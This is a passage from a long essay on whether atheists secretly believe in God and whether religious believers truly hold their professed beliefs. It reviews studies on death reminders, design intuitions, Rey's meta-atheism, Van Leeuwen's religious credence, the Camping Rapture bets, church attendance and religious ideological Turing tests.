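Alogna and colleagues do not think the question is settled. Some psychologists treat behaviour as a sign of belief, or even as part of it. By that standard, a frightened sceptic believes in ghosts a little. But the same standard would also change which beliefs we attribute to religious people. Alogna and colleagues cite research in which people who said that God is everywhere described him as able to attend to only one problem at a time. If quick reactions reveal real beliefs, those people do not believe in an omnipresent God.

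### Reminders of death

According to an old saying, there are no atheists in foxholes. Jong, Halberstadt and Bluemke (2012), in *Foxhole atheism, revisited*, tested a milder version by prompting people to think about death. On a questionnaire, the prompt made Christians more confident that supernatural beings exist and non-religious people more confident that they do not.

Indirect measures gave a different result. In one task, 71 students sorted 20 nouns as "real" or "imaginary" as quickly as they could. After thinking about death, religious students were faster to call religious things such as God and heaven real, and non-religious students were slower to call them imaginary. Both religious and non-religious people also shifted towards belief on a test of how closely they associate religious ideas with being real. Medical Xpress (2012) quotes the conclusion that these beliefs work unconsciously,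 so that "even avowed atheists" can benefit from them.

However, the non-religious students still called God imaginary. They just took longer to do so, which can have several causes. Someone who has just been thinking about her own death may linger on the word "heaven" because it suddenly matters to her. *No Atheists in Foxholes (2012)* reports that evidence for an afterlife eased atheists' worries about death, which suggests that they would like an afterlife, but they can want one without believing in it.

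These effects may also be unreliable. Pacific Standard's *Do Atheists Have Deathbed Conversions?* describes a later study in which thoughts of death led atheists to reaffirm their non-religious outlook. *Many Labs 4*, from the same series of replications that confirmed the false consensus effect, did not reproduce a classic finding that reminders of death make people defend their worldview. I therefore put little weight on small differences in reaction time after such reminders.

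### Judging nature in under a second

The most careful of these experiments is about the natural world. Järnefelt, Canfield and Kelemen (2015), in *The divided mind of a disbeliever*, showed people 120 pictures and asked whether "any being purposefully made the thing in the picture". Forty showed natural things, such as a giraffe, a mountain or a hurricane. The others were controls: coloured shapes, for which the right answer was always no, and objects such as scissors and cartoon characters such as Spiderman, for which it was yes. Half of the participants could take their time, and the others had 865 milliseconds per picture. (The halves were unequal, because more people in the fast group failed the checks on accuracy.)

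They ran the experiment with a mixed North American sample, with members of American atheist and secular organisations, and with non-religious Finns. The table shows how often people said that some being had made a natural thing, and how often they wrongly said that nobody had made a cartoon character:

| Group | Natural things "made", unhurried | Natural things "made", at speed | Cartoons "not made", unhurried | Cartoons "not made", at speed |
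|---|---|---|---|---|
| Religious North Americans | 64% | 80% | 6% | 13% |
| Non-religious North Americans | 22% | 38% | 12% | 23% |
| American atheist groups | 3% | 16% | 3% | 17% |
| Non-religious Finns | 12% | 22% | 4% | 11% |

Järnefelt and colleagues conclude that people have an automatic tendency to see nature as designed, and that atheists override it when they have time. The American atheists' answers also fit the simpler explanation that hurrying made them worse at telling pictures of natural things from cartoons. Hurrying raised their "made" answers for natural things by 13 points and their "not made" answers for cartoons by 14.

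The researchers anticipated this objection. They think atheists were trying to say no to anything that looked alive, which would make them get the cartoons wrong. They also asked other participants whether a *human* had made each thing, and hurried atheists said yes for only 4% of natural things, so the answers were not random. This is a reasonable defence, but it is obvious that no human made a giraffe, and people make fewer mistakes on easy questions.

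The word "being" also matters. The instructions said that it could mean any being that makes things deliberately, and people who agreed with statements such as "Nature is a powerful being" or "the Earth is alive" said yes more often. Half of the members of atheist groups rejected every statement of this kind and every statement about God. When hurried, this half said that some being had made 5% of the natural things, the same as the figure for humans. Finns who rejected all such statements still said that a being had made 17%, against 6% for humans. These subgroups are small, so neither result is firm.

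A follow-up paper, *Reasoning about nature's agency and design in the cultural context of China*, notes that the tendency to see design in nature can have causes other than belief in a creator God, and that people can express it in other ways. An atheist who half thinks of Nature as an agent has a non-scientific idea about nature, but this is not belief in the God described in Romans.

### Belief in belief

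In *Breaking the Spell* (2006), the philosopher Daniel Dennett distinguished believing in God from believing that belief in God is a good thing, which he called "belief in belief". People can also mistake this second belief for faith. *Belief in belief* (Gervais, McKay and colleagues, 2025) tested whether atheists hold it by surveying 3,804 people in eight fairly secular countries: Canada, China, Czechia, Japan, the Netherlands, Sweden, the United Kingdom and Vietnam.

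They adapted an experiment by the philosopher Joshua Knobe. In the original, a company's boss hears that a new policy will make money and harm the environment. He says he cares only about the money, and goes ahead. Most people say he harmed the environment intentionally. If the policy helps the environment, most people say he did not help it intentionally. People seem more likely to call a side effect intentional when they think it is bad, so researchers can use these answers to infer which side effects people think are bad.

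In the new version, a journalist tells her editor that a story about religion will sell newspapers and will also make some people believe that God doesn't exist. The editor doesn't care about that, publishes the story for the money, and some readers lose their faith. Other participants read an otherwise identical version in which some readers come to believe in God. All participants then answered yes or no when asked whether the editor had intended the change.

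The odds that people said the editor intended the result were 1.42 times as high when he created atheists rather than believers. For example, if 40% said he intended to create believers, about 49% would say he intended to create atheists. The ratio was highest in the United Kingdom, at 1.80, and there was practically no effect in Vietnam. Among atheists alone, the estimated ratio was about 1.6, with a plausible range from 1.1 to 2.5.

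Gervais and colleagues interpret this as an intuitive preference for belief, even among atheists. They think this preference is a cultural leftover. Religions shaped moral ideas for centuries, and people still grow up surrounded by churches and temples, even if they stop attending them. This account would also explain why some atheists associate atheism with immorality.

Even if this is right, it doesn't show whether atheists believe in God, because the participants never answered a question that depended on whether God exists. A woman who thinks there is no God might be glad that her dying grandmother expects to go to heaven, just as parents can enjoy their children's belief in Santa Claus without sharing it.

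The result might not show a preference for belief either. Gervais and colleagues acknowledge that participants may have imagined different stories, since an article that destroys people's faith may well be about something terrible, such as abuse by priests. They say people may also infer more about someone's intentions from an action that breaks a social norm. For example, we learn more about a man's fondness for academic robes if he wears them at the beach than at a graduation. They argue that this effect of norms should matter less in countries where few people expect others to be religious.

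The effect was about as strong among believers as among atheists on all three measures of religiousness, which is another reason for doubt. If the task measured how much people like belief in God, devout participants should have shown a much larger effect than atheists, unless everyone had absorbed the same attitude from the culture. The imagined-story explanation predicts the result more directly, because believers and atheists can easily picture the same scandal.

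### The believers' best reply

A thoughtful believer could say, without accusing anyone of lying, that God gave everyone a natural awareness of him, and that atheists have learned to ignore it but still show it when they are hurried or frightened. She could add that each experiment may be weak alone, but their results agree. The Christian philosopher Alvin Plantinga has revived a similar idea of Calvin's, and Penner, in *Cognitive Science of Religion, Atheism, and Theism*, argues that research on the origins of religion gives it some support. But he thinks this holds only for people who already believe in God, and that the research is not evidence for God's existence.

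This reply is much more plausible than the Rebellion Thesis, but it drops most of the thesis's accusation against atheists. A natural tendency to form a belief is not the belief itself, just as a tendency to see two lines as unequal is not a belief that they are. Plantinga also holds that sin can damage this awareness of God. An atheist who has lost this awareness does not secretly believe in God, whoever is to blame for the loss.

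The idea that atheists suppress a belief in God also makes predictions, and some have failed. If disbelief depends on suppressing intuitions, strengthening people's ability to suppress them should make supernatural thinking rarer. In *Supernatural Belief Is Not Modulated by Intuitive Thinking Style or Cognitive Inhibition*, Miguel Farias and colleagues (2017) used mild electrical brain stimulation to strengthen this ability in 44 people. The stimulation did not measurably change how often they explained events by supernatural causes. *Proximate and ultimate causes of supernatural beliefs* reports that the expected link between religiousness and intuitive thinking appeared in only 3 of 13 countries.

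Some atheists may also never have had a belief in God to suppress. *The origins of religious disbelief* argues that disbelief has cultural and motivational causes as well as cognitive ones. In national samples from the United States, Czechia and Slovakia, one consistent predictor of atheism was growing up without seeing people show through their actions that their faith was sincere. A child whose parents never prayed or went to church may never have come to believe in God.

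### What atheists say about themselves

When Pew asked religiously unaffiliated Americans why they had no religion, the most common reason they gave was that they questioned religious teachings. These answers cannot prove that disbelief is sincere, because people who were deceiving themselves would give them too, and people often don't notice what causes their beliefs. But a believer who dismisses the answers on these grounds should be equally suspicious of believers' accounts of why they believe.

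Testimony is more useful against the claim that atheists want there to be no God. Some do, including the philosopher Thomas Nagel, who wrote in *The Last Word* (1997), "I hope there is no God!" Believers often quote him, but a person can hope that something is false without thinking it is true. Other people have lost their faith against their wishes. Charles Darwin, who ended up an agnostic, wrote in his autobiography that he had been very unwilling to give up Christianity and used to daydream that someone would find old manuscripts at Pompeii confirming the Gospels. Anyone who claims that all non-believers are rebelling against God has to treat this memory as false.

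If Daniel turned pale when someone asked him to dare God to hurt his children, Ruth could reasonably conclude that the idea of God still affects him emotionally. To conclude that he believes in God, she would need to see him rely on God when something important depended on it, for example by refusing medical treatment because he expected a miracle. Participants in these experiments weren't observed doing anything like that. A stronger test of Calvin's idea would use atheists whose families had never been religious and have them dare both God and Zeus. If they reacted more to God, upbringing would be a less likely explanation, though they could still have picked up the idea of God from the culture around them. Even then, Daniel could be telling the truth when he says he doesn't believe.

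## The claim that believers do not really believe

Daniel could turn Ruth's accusation around and say that she does not really believe in God. Some atheists think this about believers in general. The philosopher Georges Rey (2009) defends the strongest version of this view in *Meta-atheism*. He thinks that many Western adults who have learned some science and sincerely say that they believe in God deceive themselves, and that "at some level they believe the claim is false".

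Rey accuses believers of deceiving themselves rather than lying. Unlike a liar, someone who deceives herself says what she takes to be true, although at some level she has concluded the opposite. Rey's everyday examples include people who ignore obvious signs that their spouse is unfaithful, and parents who exaggerate their child's talents even to themselves. He allows that believers may also believe in God at some other level, and he admits that he cannot prove his thesis. The thesis is about believers, so it could be true even if God exists.

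### Four questions about a belief

Whether someone "really believes" can mean several things. Suppose Ruth says that God answers prayers. We can ask about:

- her sincerity, meaning whether she holds the belief she professes;
- her confidence, meaning how sure she is;
- her consistency, meaning whether her actions, feelings and other beliefs fit with it;
- her evidence-sensitivity, meaning whether she would change her mind if the evidence went against it.

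A person can be sincere about a belief without acting consistently with it or responding to evidence against it. A smoker can sincerely and confidently believe that smoking kills, and still smoke. A mother can sincerely and confidently believe that her son is innocent and spend her savings on his defence, yet ignore all the evidence against him. Someone who deceives herself is not lying, but she is not sincere in this sense, because she does not hold the belief wholeheartedly, if at all. Rey's conclusion about self-deception is therefore about sincerity, but most of his evidence is about whether believers act consistently with their beliefs and respond to evidence.

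### Too obvious to miss

Rey gives eleven overlapping reasons for his thesis. The first is that the case against God is obvious. He thinks anyone with an average high-school education can see what is wrong with the usual arguments for God's existence, and would reject the same reasoning about ghosts. Since believers are not stupid, he infers that those who keep their belief after someone has pointed out the errors are deceiving themselves.

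The argument that believers do not really believe persuades only people who already find atheism obvious. Naive realism encourages this inference, and Christians make a parallel one when they cite Romans to argue that atheists really know God exists. The two arguments cannot both be right, and neither gives an outsider a reason to prefer it. *Rey's Meta-Atheism* (2005), a reply to an earlier version of Rey's paper, adds that a lack of evidence for something counts against it only in some contexts.

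Rey's other reasons depend less on atheism. One is that believers seem uninterested in details. Someone who thinks O.J. Simpson did not kill his ex-wife expects there to be further facts, such as another person's fingerprints. But when Rey asks believers how God produced light by saying "Let there be light", most giggle or treat the question as inappropriate. He compares the question to asking what Hamlet had for breakfast, and suspects that people understand religious stories as something like fiction.

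He also tells his students about a judge who loved a confessed murderer, released him, and shot his own son to atone for the crime. Many are horrified before they notice the similarity to the Christian account of Jesus's death.

Both observations have other explanations. Some Christians care a great deal about the details of creation and build museums to explain them. Others say openly that they do not read Genesis literally, so they have no reason to expect details. Most Christians also think that Jesus went to his death willingly and was himself God, so his case is quite different from that of the judge's son.

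Rey quotes a passage from John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* (1859) as support. Mill wrote that Christians call the poor blessed and say that they should love their neighbours as themselves, yet scarcely one in a thousand judges his own conduct by these rules. But Mill thought they were sincere, and believed these things as people believe "what they have always heard lauded and never discussed". Such inconsistency does not require anyone to think, at any level, that the rules are wrong.

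### Grief and the fear of death

Rey's best-known argument is about death. He imagines a young, religious couple, both seriously ill. In one version, the wife leaves for a luxurious convalescent hospital, and her husband will join her in two years. In the other, she is about to die, and he will die two years later. Rey says that if the husband really expects to meet her in heaven, he should be at least as glad in the second case as in the first, but he expects the husband to grieve like anyone else. Rey also asks why religious music for the dead, such as Mozart's Requiem, is so mournful if believers think the dead are in heaven.

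Richard Dawkins makes a similar point in *The God Delusion*, in a passage quoted in Skeptic Ink's *BOOK CLUB* (2008). When Cardinal Basil Hume told the Abbot of Ampleforth that he was dying, the abbot congratulated him and said he wished he could come too. Dawkins thinks the story is striking because so few believers react like this.

The argument assumes that nobody who expects paradise would fear death or grieve. The philosopher Scott Hill rejects this assumption for three reasons in *Why people who believe in God fear death* (2025).

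His first reason is that fear of death is much older than belief in heaven. Animals that feared death survived to have more offspring, so humans inherited a fear that is hard to reason away. A believer can fear death just as visitors to the glass Skywalk fear the drop even though they know the floor will hold. Grief also has causes that do not depend on ideas about death. Young animals call out and search when briefly separated from a parent, then become withdrawn. Separation alone causes this, and a believer whose wife has died is separated from her even if he expects to see her again.

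The second reason believers may fear death is risk. Hill asks us to imagine rolling a twenty-sided die and waiting two days for the result. A 1 means hell, a 2 means you cease to exist, and any other number means paradise. You would be right to be 90% confident of paradise, but you would probably still spend the two days in dread. A believer who is 90% sure of heaven is in a similar position. Her fear shows that she is not certain, but someone who is 90% sure of something believes it by any ordinary standard. Some of her fear may even come from her religion, since an atheist has no reason to fear hell.

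The third reason is that people who will meet again still lose something when one of them dies. On the traditional Christian view, the couple will no longer be married in heaven, and the wife will have changed in ways her husband cannot picture. A widower in his twenties may also have to wait fifty years instead of two, and bring up their children without her. Hill compares this to a woman who mourns her marriage even though she thinks her divorce is best for everyone. He also quotes the Christian philosopher Nicholas Wolterstorff, who lost his son Eric and wrote that he did not grieve without hope, but that "nothing fills the void of his absence".

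Hill is less convincing about the deaths of strangers. We think it is bad when a distant stranger dies, although we lose nobody. He argues that evolution gave people the belief that death is bad for humans because this belief makes them more likely to help one another. If so, some believers think both that death is bad for a stranger and that the stranger has gone somewhere better. Unless they reconcile the two, for example by thinking that the stranger lost a good life on earth, Hill's explanation implies that their beliefs are sincere but somewhat inconsistent.

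His reply shows that people can believe in heaven and still feel grief and fear, but it does not show that those who profess the belief hold it. A better test is whether people who profess stronger belief fear death less, which we would not expect if they did not believe what they professed. Faithwire's *Are You Afraid to Die?* (2017) describes a review of 100 articles, published between 1961 and 2014 and covering 26,000 people, which found that the very religious and atheists feared death less than people in between. In-Mind's *Death and deities* reports a similar result from a survey of students by Jong and colleagues. Among religious students, stronger belief in things such as God and heaven went with less fear of death, while among non-religious students it went with more.

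This pattern can explain why some surveys find believers more afraid than atheists. Suppose fear averages 3 out of 10 among both atheists and devout believers, and 6 among half-hearted believers. If a quarter of believers are devout, believers as a whole average 5.25, well above the atheists. Anyone who concluded from this average that faith gives no comfort would be wrong about the devout.

The evidence is correlational, and people who want to look devout may play down their fear of death. Religious teaching could also matter. Patheos reports an analysis that found Catholics fear death far more than Protestants or people with no religion. Some Protestants may be more confident of going straight to heaven, though the analysis cannot show this.

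### Prayers that nobody says

Rey also argues that people who pray for help do not behave as if they expected to receive it. If they thought prayer worked, he says, they would want the US National Institutes of Health to compare different kinds of prayer, just as they would want it to test whether soya beans prevent cancer. He says they would also pray for things that cannot happen by themselves, yet nobody expects prayer to cure a wooden leg. The writer Sam Harris, quoted in Why Evolution Is True's *God* (2026), makes the same point by proposing that a billion Christians pray for God to regrow one amputee's limb.

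Rey wrote that he would stand corrected if anyone had seriously studied the effects of prayer. Researchers have, though Harris complains that their studies cover only unmiraculous events such as recovery from heart surgery. But Rey is right that most believers show little interest in such studies.

Believers' reluctance to pray for new limbs does not show that they think nobody is listening. A woman who has seen that God does not regrow limbs and who prays instead for courage or a good surgeon has adjusted her expectations to the evidence. She might believe that God works through ordinary events, or that he hears requests and usually refuses them. An atheist can fairly object that this belief is now very hard to refute, and so not sensitive enough to evidence. But that is also a reason to expect a sincere believer to behave as Rey describes.

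### Factual belief and religious credence

The philosopher Neil Van Leeuwen thinks that Rey noticed a real pattern, but he explains it differently. In 2014 he argued in *Religious Credence is not Factual Belief* that the word "belief" covers at least two attitudes, or ways of relating to an idea. For example, people can suppose, imagine or believe that there is a beech tree in the garden, and these are different attitudes to the same idea. He calls the matter-of-fact attitude "factual belief" and the attitude that many people take to religious ideas "religious credence".

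Factual belief has three characteristics that religious credence lacks, as Van Leeuwen, in *Beyond Fakers and Fanatics*, explains:

| Characteristic | Factual belief | Religious credence |
|---|---|---|
| Guides behaviour in every setting | A man pretending that a concrete room is a forest still avoids banging his head on the floor | Some Christians act on their religion on Sundays and ignore it for the rest of the week |
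| Shapes other thinking | Facts about London affect how we imagine Sherlock Holmes's adventures there | People who say that God is everywhere often forget this when they follow a story about him |
| Gives way to evidence | Someone who sees that the water cooler is empty stops believing that it is full | Young-earth creationists keep their view despite the geological evidence |

Imagination lacks these characteristics too. Stories about Sherlock Holmes do not change whom we expect to meet in London.

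Religious credence also has three features of its own. People think acting on it is virtuous. They elaborate on it freely, for example by adding details about saints and demons that do not follow from anything they already accept. And they take it from people such as priests, whose authority comes from their position rather than their evidence.

Van Leeuwen describes religious believers as having two maps of the world. An actress who plays Lady Macbeth uses one map to portray a murderous queen and the other to avoid falling off the stage. When a barista calls her real name the next day, she answers to it, even if she is rehearsing her lines in her head. Similarly, a Catholic at Mass treats the wafer as the body of Christ and also knows that it is a small thing to pick up and swallow.

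### Neither lying nor pretending

Despite the comparison with imagination, Van Leeuwen does not think that ordinary believers are pretending. He applies that description to fakers, such as clergy who have lost all belief in God and knowingly act as if they still believe to keep their jobs. Ordinary believers do not notice that their attitude to God differs from their attitude to furniture, and their credences are part of who they are. He thinks that most believers are neither fakers nor fanatics, whose religious ideas guide them in every situation.

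Van Leeuwen claims that a great many religious attitudes are credences, not that all of them are, and that the number varies between communities. *The Factual Belief Fallacy* calls this an existence claim. Ruth's belief in God could therefore be as matter-of-fact as her belief that Daniel has a desk.

Van Leeuwen's view is gentler than Rey's. Rey says believers think, at some level, that their religion is false, whereas a person can have a credence without any contrary belief. The two views are closer about death, though. Van Leeuwen writes that credence in an afterlife does not remove "the factual belief that death is final". A person who has both is in roughly the position Rey describes.

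Van Leeuwen's most striking evidence, quoted in *Two Paradigms for Religious Representation*, comes from Erik Duhaime's 2015 study of Muslim shopkeepers in Marrakech. Each shopkeeper could choose 20 dirhams for himself, 10 for himself and 30 for charity, or nothing for himself and 60 for charity. All of those who chose while the call to prayer was audible gave the whole 60 to charity, compared with fewer than half of those who chose in the 20 minutes afterwards.

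Other studies have found similar patterns. The Vezo people of Madagascar are more likely to say that a dead ancestor can see and think if a researcher asks them in the context of a ritual. In predominantly Christian American states, people look at less pornography than other Americans on Sundays and more on other days. The second finding compares states, not individuals, so the people who abstain on Sundays may not be the ones who view more on other days.

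These findings are about how consistently beliefs guide behaviour, and they may reflect attention more than a special kind of belief. Someone who has just checked her bank balance spends less than she did an hour earlier, even though she already knew how little she had. The shopkeepers may similarly have believed all day that God was watching, but thought about it only when they heard the call. Van Leeuwen argues that his claim is falsifiable, because he would be wrong if researchers looked persistently and never found situations in which credences fail to guide behaviour. But that test is easy to pass, since researchers could also find situations in which the belief that smoking kills fails to guide behaviour.

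### Disbelief in belief

The philosopher Maarten Boudry and the biologist Jerry Coyne replied to Van Leeuwen in *Disbelief in Belief*. Their abstract, reprinted in Why Evolution Is True's *I’m a philosopher!* (2015), argues that religious people by and large "genuinely believe what they profess to believe". They point to people who act on religious ideas at great cost, including the September 11 hijackers, who prepared their bodies for paradise before the attacks. They also argue that resistance to evidence and incoherence are common in irrational beliefs of all kinds, so these features do not set religion apart. Secular people, they think, find some doctrines so implausible that they cannot accept that anyone believes them. They call this "disbelief in belief". (Dennett's "belief in belief", the view that faith is a good thing, is a separate idea.)

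If believers do believe what they profess, the claim that they don't is another kind of out-group misperception, and Rey's incredulity at religious arguments is a good example of how it can start.

Van Leeuwen answered that, by his calculation, the hijackers' attitude must be rare. There are about 1.6 billion Muslims, and at least half of those surveyed in a range of countries say that the Qur'an should be read literally. If that is true worldwide, and only men are candidates for martyrdom, there are 400 million literalist men. If just 5% of them believed in the rewards of martyrdom as the hijackers did, there would be 20 million potential attackers. But there were only 545 suicide attacks in 2014, a record year.

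The calculation assumes that a man who believes in paradise for martyrs will want to become a martyr by killing people. He may sincerely believe that suicide attacks are murder and that God will punish them. Or he may believe in the reward but love his family more. The figures show that very few Muslims are terrorists, but they give almost no evidence of how sincerely the rest believe.

Van Leeuwen also accused Boudry and Coyne of dividing believers into fakers and fanatics, with nobody in between. Coyne wrote that they had claimed no such thing. He and Boudry answered in a second paper, titled *Fakers, fanatics, and false dilemmas* according to Coyne's *Proof that I have philosophy cred* (2016).

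A more productive part of the dispute is about what to compare religion with. Boudry and Coyne note that most people accept quantum mechanics without understanding it and leave the explanation to physicists, much as Catholics leave the Trinity to theologians. Van Leeuwen replied in 2018 that religious belief should instead be compared with beliefs so ordinary that people hardly notice having them. For example, a person who is vague about whether the country is in recession may be quite clear that she has had no pay rise for four years.

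This rescues his distinction between religious and factual beliefs but makes it less surprising. If factual beliefs are mostly things like "birds have feathers", many people's views on recessions, evolution and quantum mechanics are not factual beliefs either. Religious beliefs would then be in the same class as many beliefs that people hold sincerely.

### Levy's objections

The philosopher Neil Levy thinks that Van Leeuwen has mistaken a difference in ideas for a difference in attitudes. In 2017 he argued that many religious ideas, like the formulas of physics, are hard to use in thinking. A physicist who catches a ball does not calculate its path, although she believes the formula. A believer may fail to use the idea that God is watching because it does not come easily to mind, though it comes more easily in a religious setting.

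Van Leeuwen replied that "God is watching" is simple to understand on any day of the week. Abstract doctrines such as the Trinity are difficult, but much research suggests that popular ideas about gods and spirits spread because they come naturally. He added that none of the articles Levy cited on the difficulty of processing ideas were about religious ideas. His reply is strong against the comparison with formulas but weaker against the simpler suggestion that people do not think about God all the time.

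Levy's second objection, in *There is more to belief than Van Leeuwen believes* (2024), is that what people believe explains their odd behaviour in many cases, though far from all, so those cases need no special attitude. For example, a Christian who sins on Monday may believe that God forgives people who repent, so her lapse would fit her belief well.

To meet this objection, Van Leeuwen needs cases in which the believer does nothing even though the idea is clear and plainly calls for action. He takes up such cases in a later reply to other critics. Its title, as listed in Van Leeuwen (2025), refers to credences with clear contents that "fail to motivate". Even in such cases, weakness of will could explain the inaction, as it could for the smoker.

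Some of the disagreement is about words. *Symbolic Belief in Social Cognition* divides philosophers into "splitters", who say that attitudes that express identity and ignore evidence are not beliefs in the traditional sense, and "lumpers", who count them as beliefs of an unusual kind. A splitter and a lumper can agree about everything a religious person does and feels, and disagree only about whether to call the person's attitude a belief.

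### Thinking and believing

Van Leeuwen once told a friend, an Anglican minister, that the friend believed there was a copper beech in his garden. "That's not a belief," the minister answered. "That's a fact!" If people generally talk this way, they may already distinguish something like credence from factual belief in ordinary language.

Van Leeuwen, Kara Weisman and Tanya Luhrmann tested this in *To Believe Is Not to Think* (2021). They asked people in the United States, Ghana, Thailand, China and Vanuatu to fill in the missing verbs in sentences. In all five places, people tended to use different verbs for religious and matter-of-fact beliefs, as English speakers do when they say that someone "believes" Jesus rose from the dead and "thinks" the shop is open. The difference remained when the belief was the same and only the surrounding story changed, which suggests that people were not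 simply repeating set phrases such as "believe in God".

Van Leeuwen later ran experiments with the psychologists Alejandro Vesga and Tania Lombrozo on how people explain one another's behaviour. They found that Americans distinguish beliefs that serve to track the truth from beliefs with other functions, such as signalling which group a person belongs to.

These experiments tested how people describe minds and do not show that the minds differ. English speakers may say "believe" because the claim is controversial or because it is important to the person, and neither reason implies that the person is insincere. The results do suggest that a listener may hear "I believe in God" as a statement about identity when the speaker means it as a plain statement of fact.

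### Money after the end of the world

One way to test whether people hold a belief is to offer them a choice in which they lose money if they are wrong. Ned Augenblick and colleagues did this in *The Economics of Faith* (2016). Harold Camping, an American Christian broadcaster, had predicted that God would take the faithful up to heaven on 21 May 2011 and that the world would end soon afterwards. Shortly before the date, the researchers offered some of his followers a choice between $5 immediately and a larger sum, up to $500, after it. They made the same offers to Seventh-day Adventists, who also expect Christ to return but did not accept Camping's date.

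"The Economics of Faith" (2016) reports an experiment in which followers of Harold Camping, who had predicted that the Rapture would come on May 21, 2011, and a comparison group of Seventh-day Adventists chose between $5 right away and a larger sum, up to $500, payable after that date. Almost all of Camping's followers took the $5, however large the later payment. Most of the Adventists were willing to wait for far less than $500.

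We can estimate how confident the followers were from their choice of $5 now over $500 in a few weeks. If a follower thinks she has a probability q of still being on earth to spend the money, waiting is worth 500 × q dollars to her, so she should prefer $5 only if q is below 1%. If she is so impatient that she would normally need $10 in a few weeks to give up $5 now, the limit rises to 2%. On either assumption, she was at least 98% sure of the prophecy.

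The result is good evidence that the followers were sincere, confident and consistent in a secular setting. Followers might have refused the later payment because they did not trust strangers to send it, but then the Adventists should have refused as well. Loyalty is harder to rule out. A follower who accepted the $500 would have admitted doubts to the researchers and to herself, and some people would give up $500 to avoid that.

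The experiment was small, and Camping's followers were unusual. Most Christians don't predict events on specific dates, so nobody can offer them the same bet. The findings refute the idea that religious people never mean such claims literally, but they don't show how many churchgoers are like Camping's followers. Sincere believers can also explain away contrary evidence. When nothing visible happened on 21 May, Camping said that a spiritual judgement had taken place and that the world would end in October.

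### Counting people in church

Surveys of churchgoing seem to support the sceptics, because Americans exaggerate how often they go. PRRI tested this in 2014 by asking two groups the same questions, one by telephone and the other online, without an interviewer. By telephone, 36% said they attended services at least weekly and 30% said they seldom or never did. Online, the figures were 31% and 43%. The Durango Herald reported that Catholics, mainline Protestants and people with no religion exaggerated more than others.

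Phone location data suggest a much larger gap between reported and actual attendance. In *Religious Worship Attendance in America*, the economist Devin Pope used smartphone data to measure attendance at places of worship on their main day of services. About 73% of people went at least once in a year, but only 5% went weekly, compared with about 22% who say in surveys that they do. The phone figure is probably somewhat low, because people leave phones at home, the data may miss congregations that meet in schools or houses, and people who consider themselves weekly churchgoers may be away or ill for a good part of the year.

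People who overstate their church attendance do so either to impress the interviewer or because they are describing the sort of person they think they are. We can't infer from these false answers whether they believe in God, since someone can be sure that God exists and still skip church. People with no religion also exaggerate their attendance. They have no faith to live up to, so they seem to be responding to a general expectation that decent people go to church.

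The same expectation could lead some people to say they believe in God when they do not. Pew's finding that people admit disbelief more readily on a form than to an interviewer suggests that a few do this. The attendance figures do not show how many, though, because people can misremember how often they went to church much more easily than whether they believe in God.

### Acts that would be foolish without the belief

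People judge one another's sincerity largely by watching what others do. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich (2009) called the most persuasive acts credibility-enhancing displays, meaning things that someone would be unlikely to do unless she held the belief she professes. For example, a stranger who eats a blue mushroom gives you much stronger evidence that he believes it is safe than one who only says so.

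Suppose Daniel puts the odds that a preacher believes what he says about helping the poor at 1 to 1. Hearing another sermon should not change those odds, because sincere and insincere preachers give the same sermons. Then he learns that the preacher gives away half his salary. If 10% of sincere preachers and 1% of insincere ones would do that, the odds become 10 to 1 that the preacher is sincere. If Daniel learns instead that the preacher has spent the collection on a private jet, which 2% of sincere preachers and 10% of insincere ones might do, the odds become 5 to 1 that he is insincere.

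Henrich argued that children and other learners decide which beliefs to adopt by watching whether people act on them. If he is right, a religion whose members fast, give money away and keep difficult rules should pass on its beliefs more successfully than one whose members only talk about them, and hypocrisy should make beliefs harder to pass on. This would help explain why *The origins of religious disbelief* found that people who saw few such acts as children are more likely to be atheists.

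Sacrifice does not prove belief. A man may fast to keep his family's respect, and people give up a great deal for groups whose official doctrines they doubt. Sacrifice also shows little about whether a belief responds to evidence, since people have died for beliefs that contradict each other. Failing to act on a teaching does not always show disbelief either. Almost no Christians sell all their possessions, so almost all look insincere by Mill's standard, but many may think that Jesus asked this only of one rich man.

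Outsiders see little of the behavior that would persuade them that believers are sincere. A churchgoer may give a tenth of her income by bank transfer and pray before she leaves for work, and outsiders see neither. They do hear about it when a famous pastor has an affair or buys a jet. An outsider could therefore weigh everything he knows about believers fairly and still underestimate how many are sincere.

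## Tests of mutual understanding and attempts to correct misperceptions

Daniel could test how well he understands Ruth by trying to pass for her. The economist Bryan Caplan proposed this kind of test on Econlib (2011), an economics website. Another economist, Paul Krugman, had told an interviewer that liberals can explain what conservatives think, but that conservatives cannot explain what liberals think. Caplan, a libertarian, doubted this and offered to bet on it.

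In Caplan's "ideological Turing test", a person tries to pass for one of their opponents, much as a computer tries to pass for a human in the original Turing test. Caplan thought that being able to state an opposing view as persuasively as its supporters is a sign of objectivity. He proposed a bet with Krugman in which he would join a chat room with five liberals who had doctorates in social science. Liberal readers would question everyone for an hour, then vote on who was the fake. Krugman would do the same among libertarians. Caplan wanted the two sides to be comparable, so that a professor on one would not face a television host on the other. Krugman did not take up the bet.

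Robyn Dawes, who later defended social projection as rational, ran a forerunner of the test with two colleagues in 1972. They asked student supporters ("hawks") and opponents ("doves") of the Vietnam War to write statements that a typical hawk and a typical dove on campus would endorse. According to Bet On It's *A Hawk-Dove Ideological Turing Test*, other hawks rejected more of the hawk statements written by doves than of those written by hawks, and doves likewise rejected more of the dove statements written by hawks.

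### Christians and atheists impersonate each other

Within weeks of Caplan's proposal, Leah Libresco, an American blogger who was then an atheist and later became a Catholic, applied the test to religion. Her 15 entrants were eight Christians, six atheists (including herself) and one person who claimed both labels. According to The Volokh Conspiracy's *The Next Round of Leah Libresco's Turing Test for Religion*, the entrants answered four questions as atheists and then four as Christians. Readers guessed who was sincere.

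In the atheist round, Christians wrote the three entries that convinced the most atheist judges, persuading 94%, 87% and 80% of 1,133 atheists, according to Patheos' *Who Won the Atheist Round?* (2012). Libresco did best among the real atheists, with 71%. The Christian round had 93 Christian and 85 atheist judges. Libresco's impersonation convinced 78% of the Christians, more than any real Christian did, according to Patheos' *Christian Round Winners* (2012).

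The winners stand out, but the averages are much closer together. This table gives the average share of judges who were convinced, leaving out the entrant with both labels:

| Round and judges | Entries by Christians | Entries by atheists |
|---|---|---|
| Answering as atheists, atheist judges | 62% | 56% |
| Answering as Christians, Christian judges | 59% | 49% |
| Answering as Christians, atheist judges | 53% | 55% |

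Atheist judges found the Christian entrants slightly more convincing as atheists than the atheist entrants. But there were only eight Christians in that round, and their individual scores ranged from 25% to 94%, so a few different entrants could easily have reversed the order. Having 1,133 judges makes each entry's score precise, but eight volunteers are still not a good sample of Christians.

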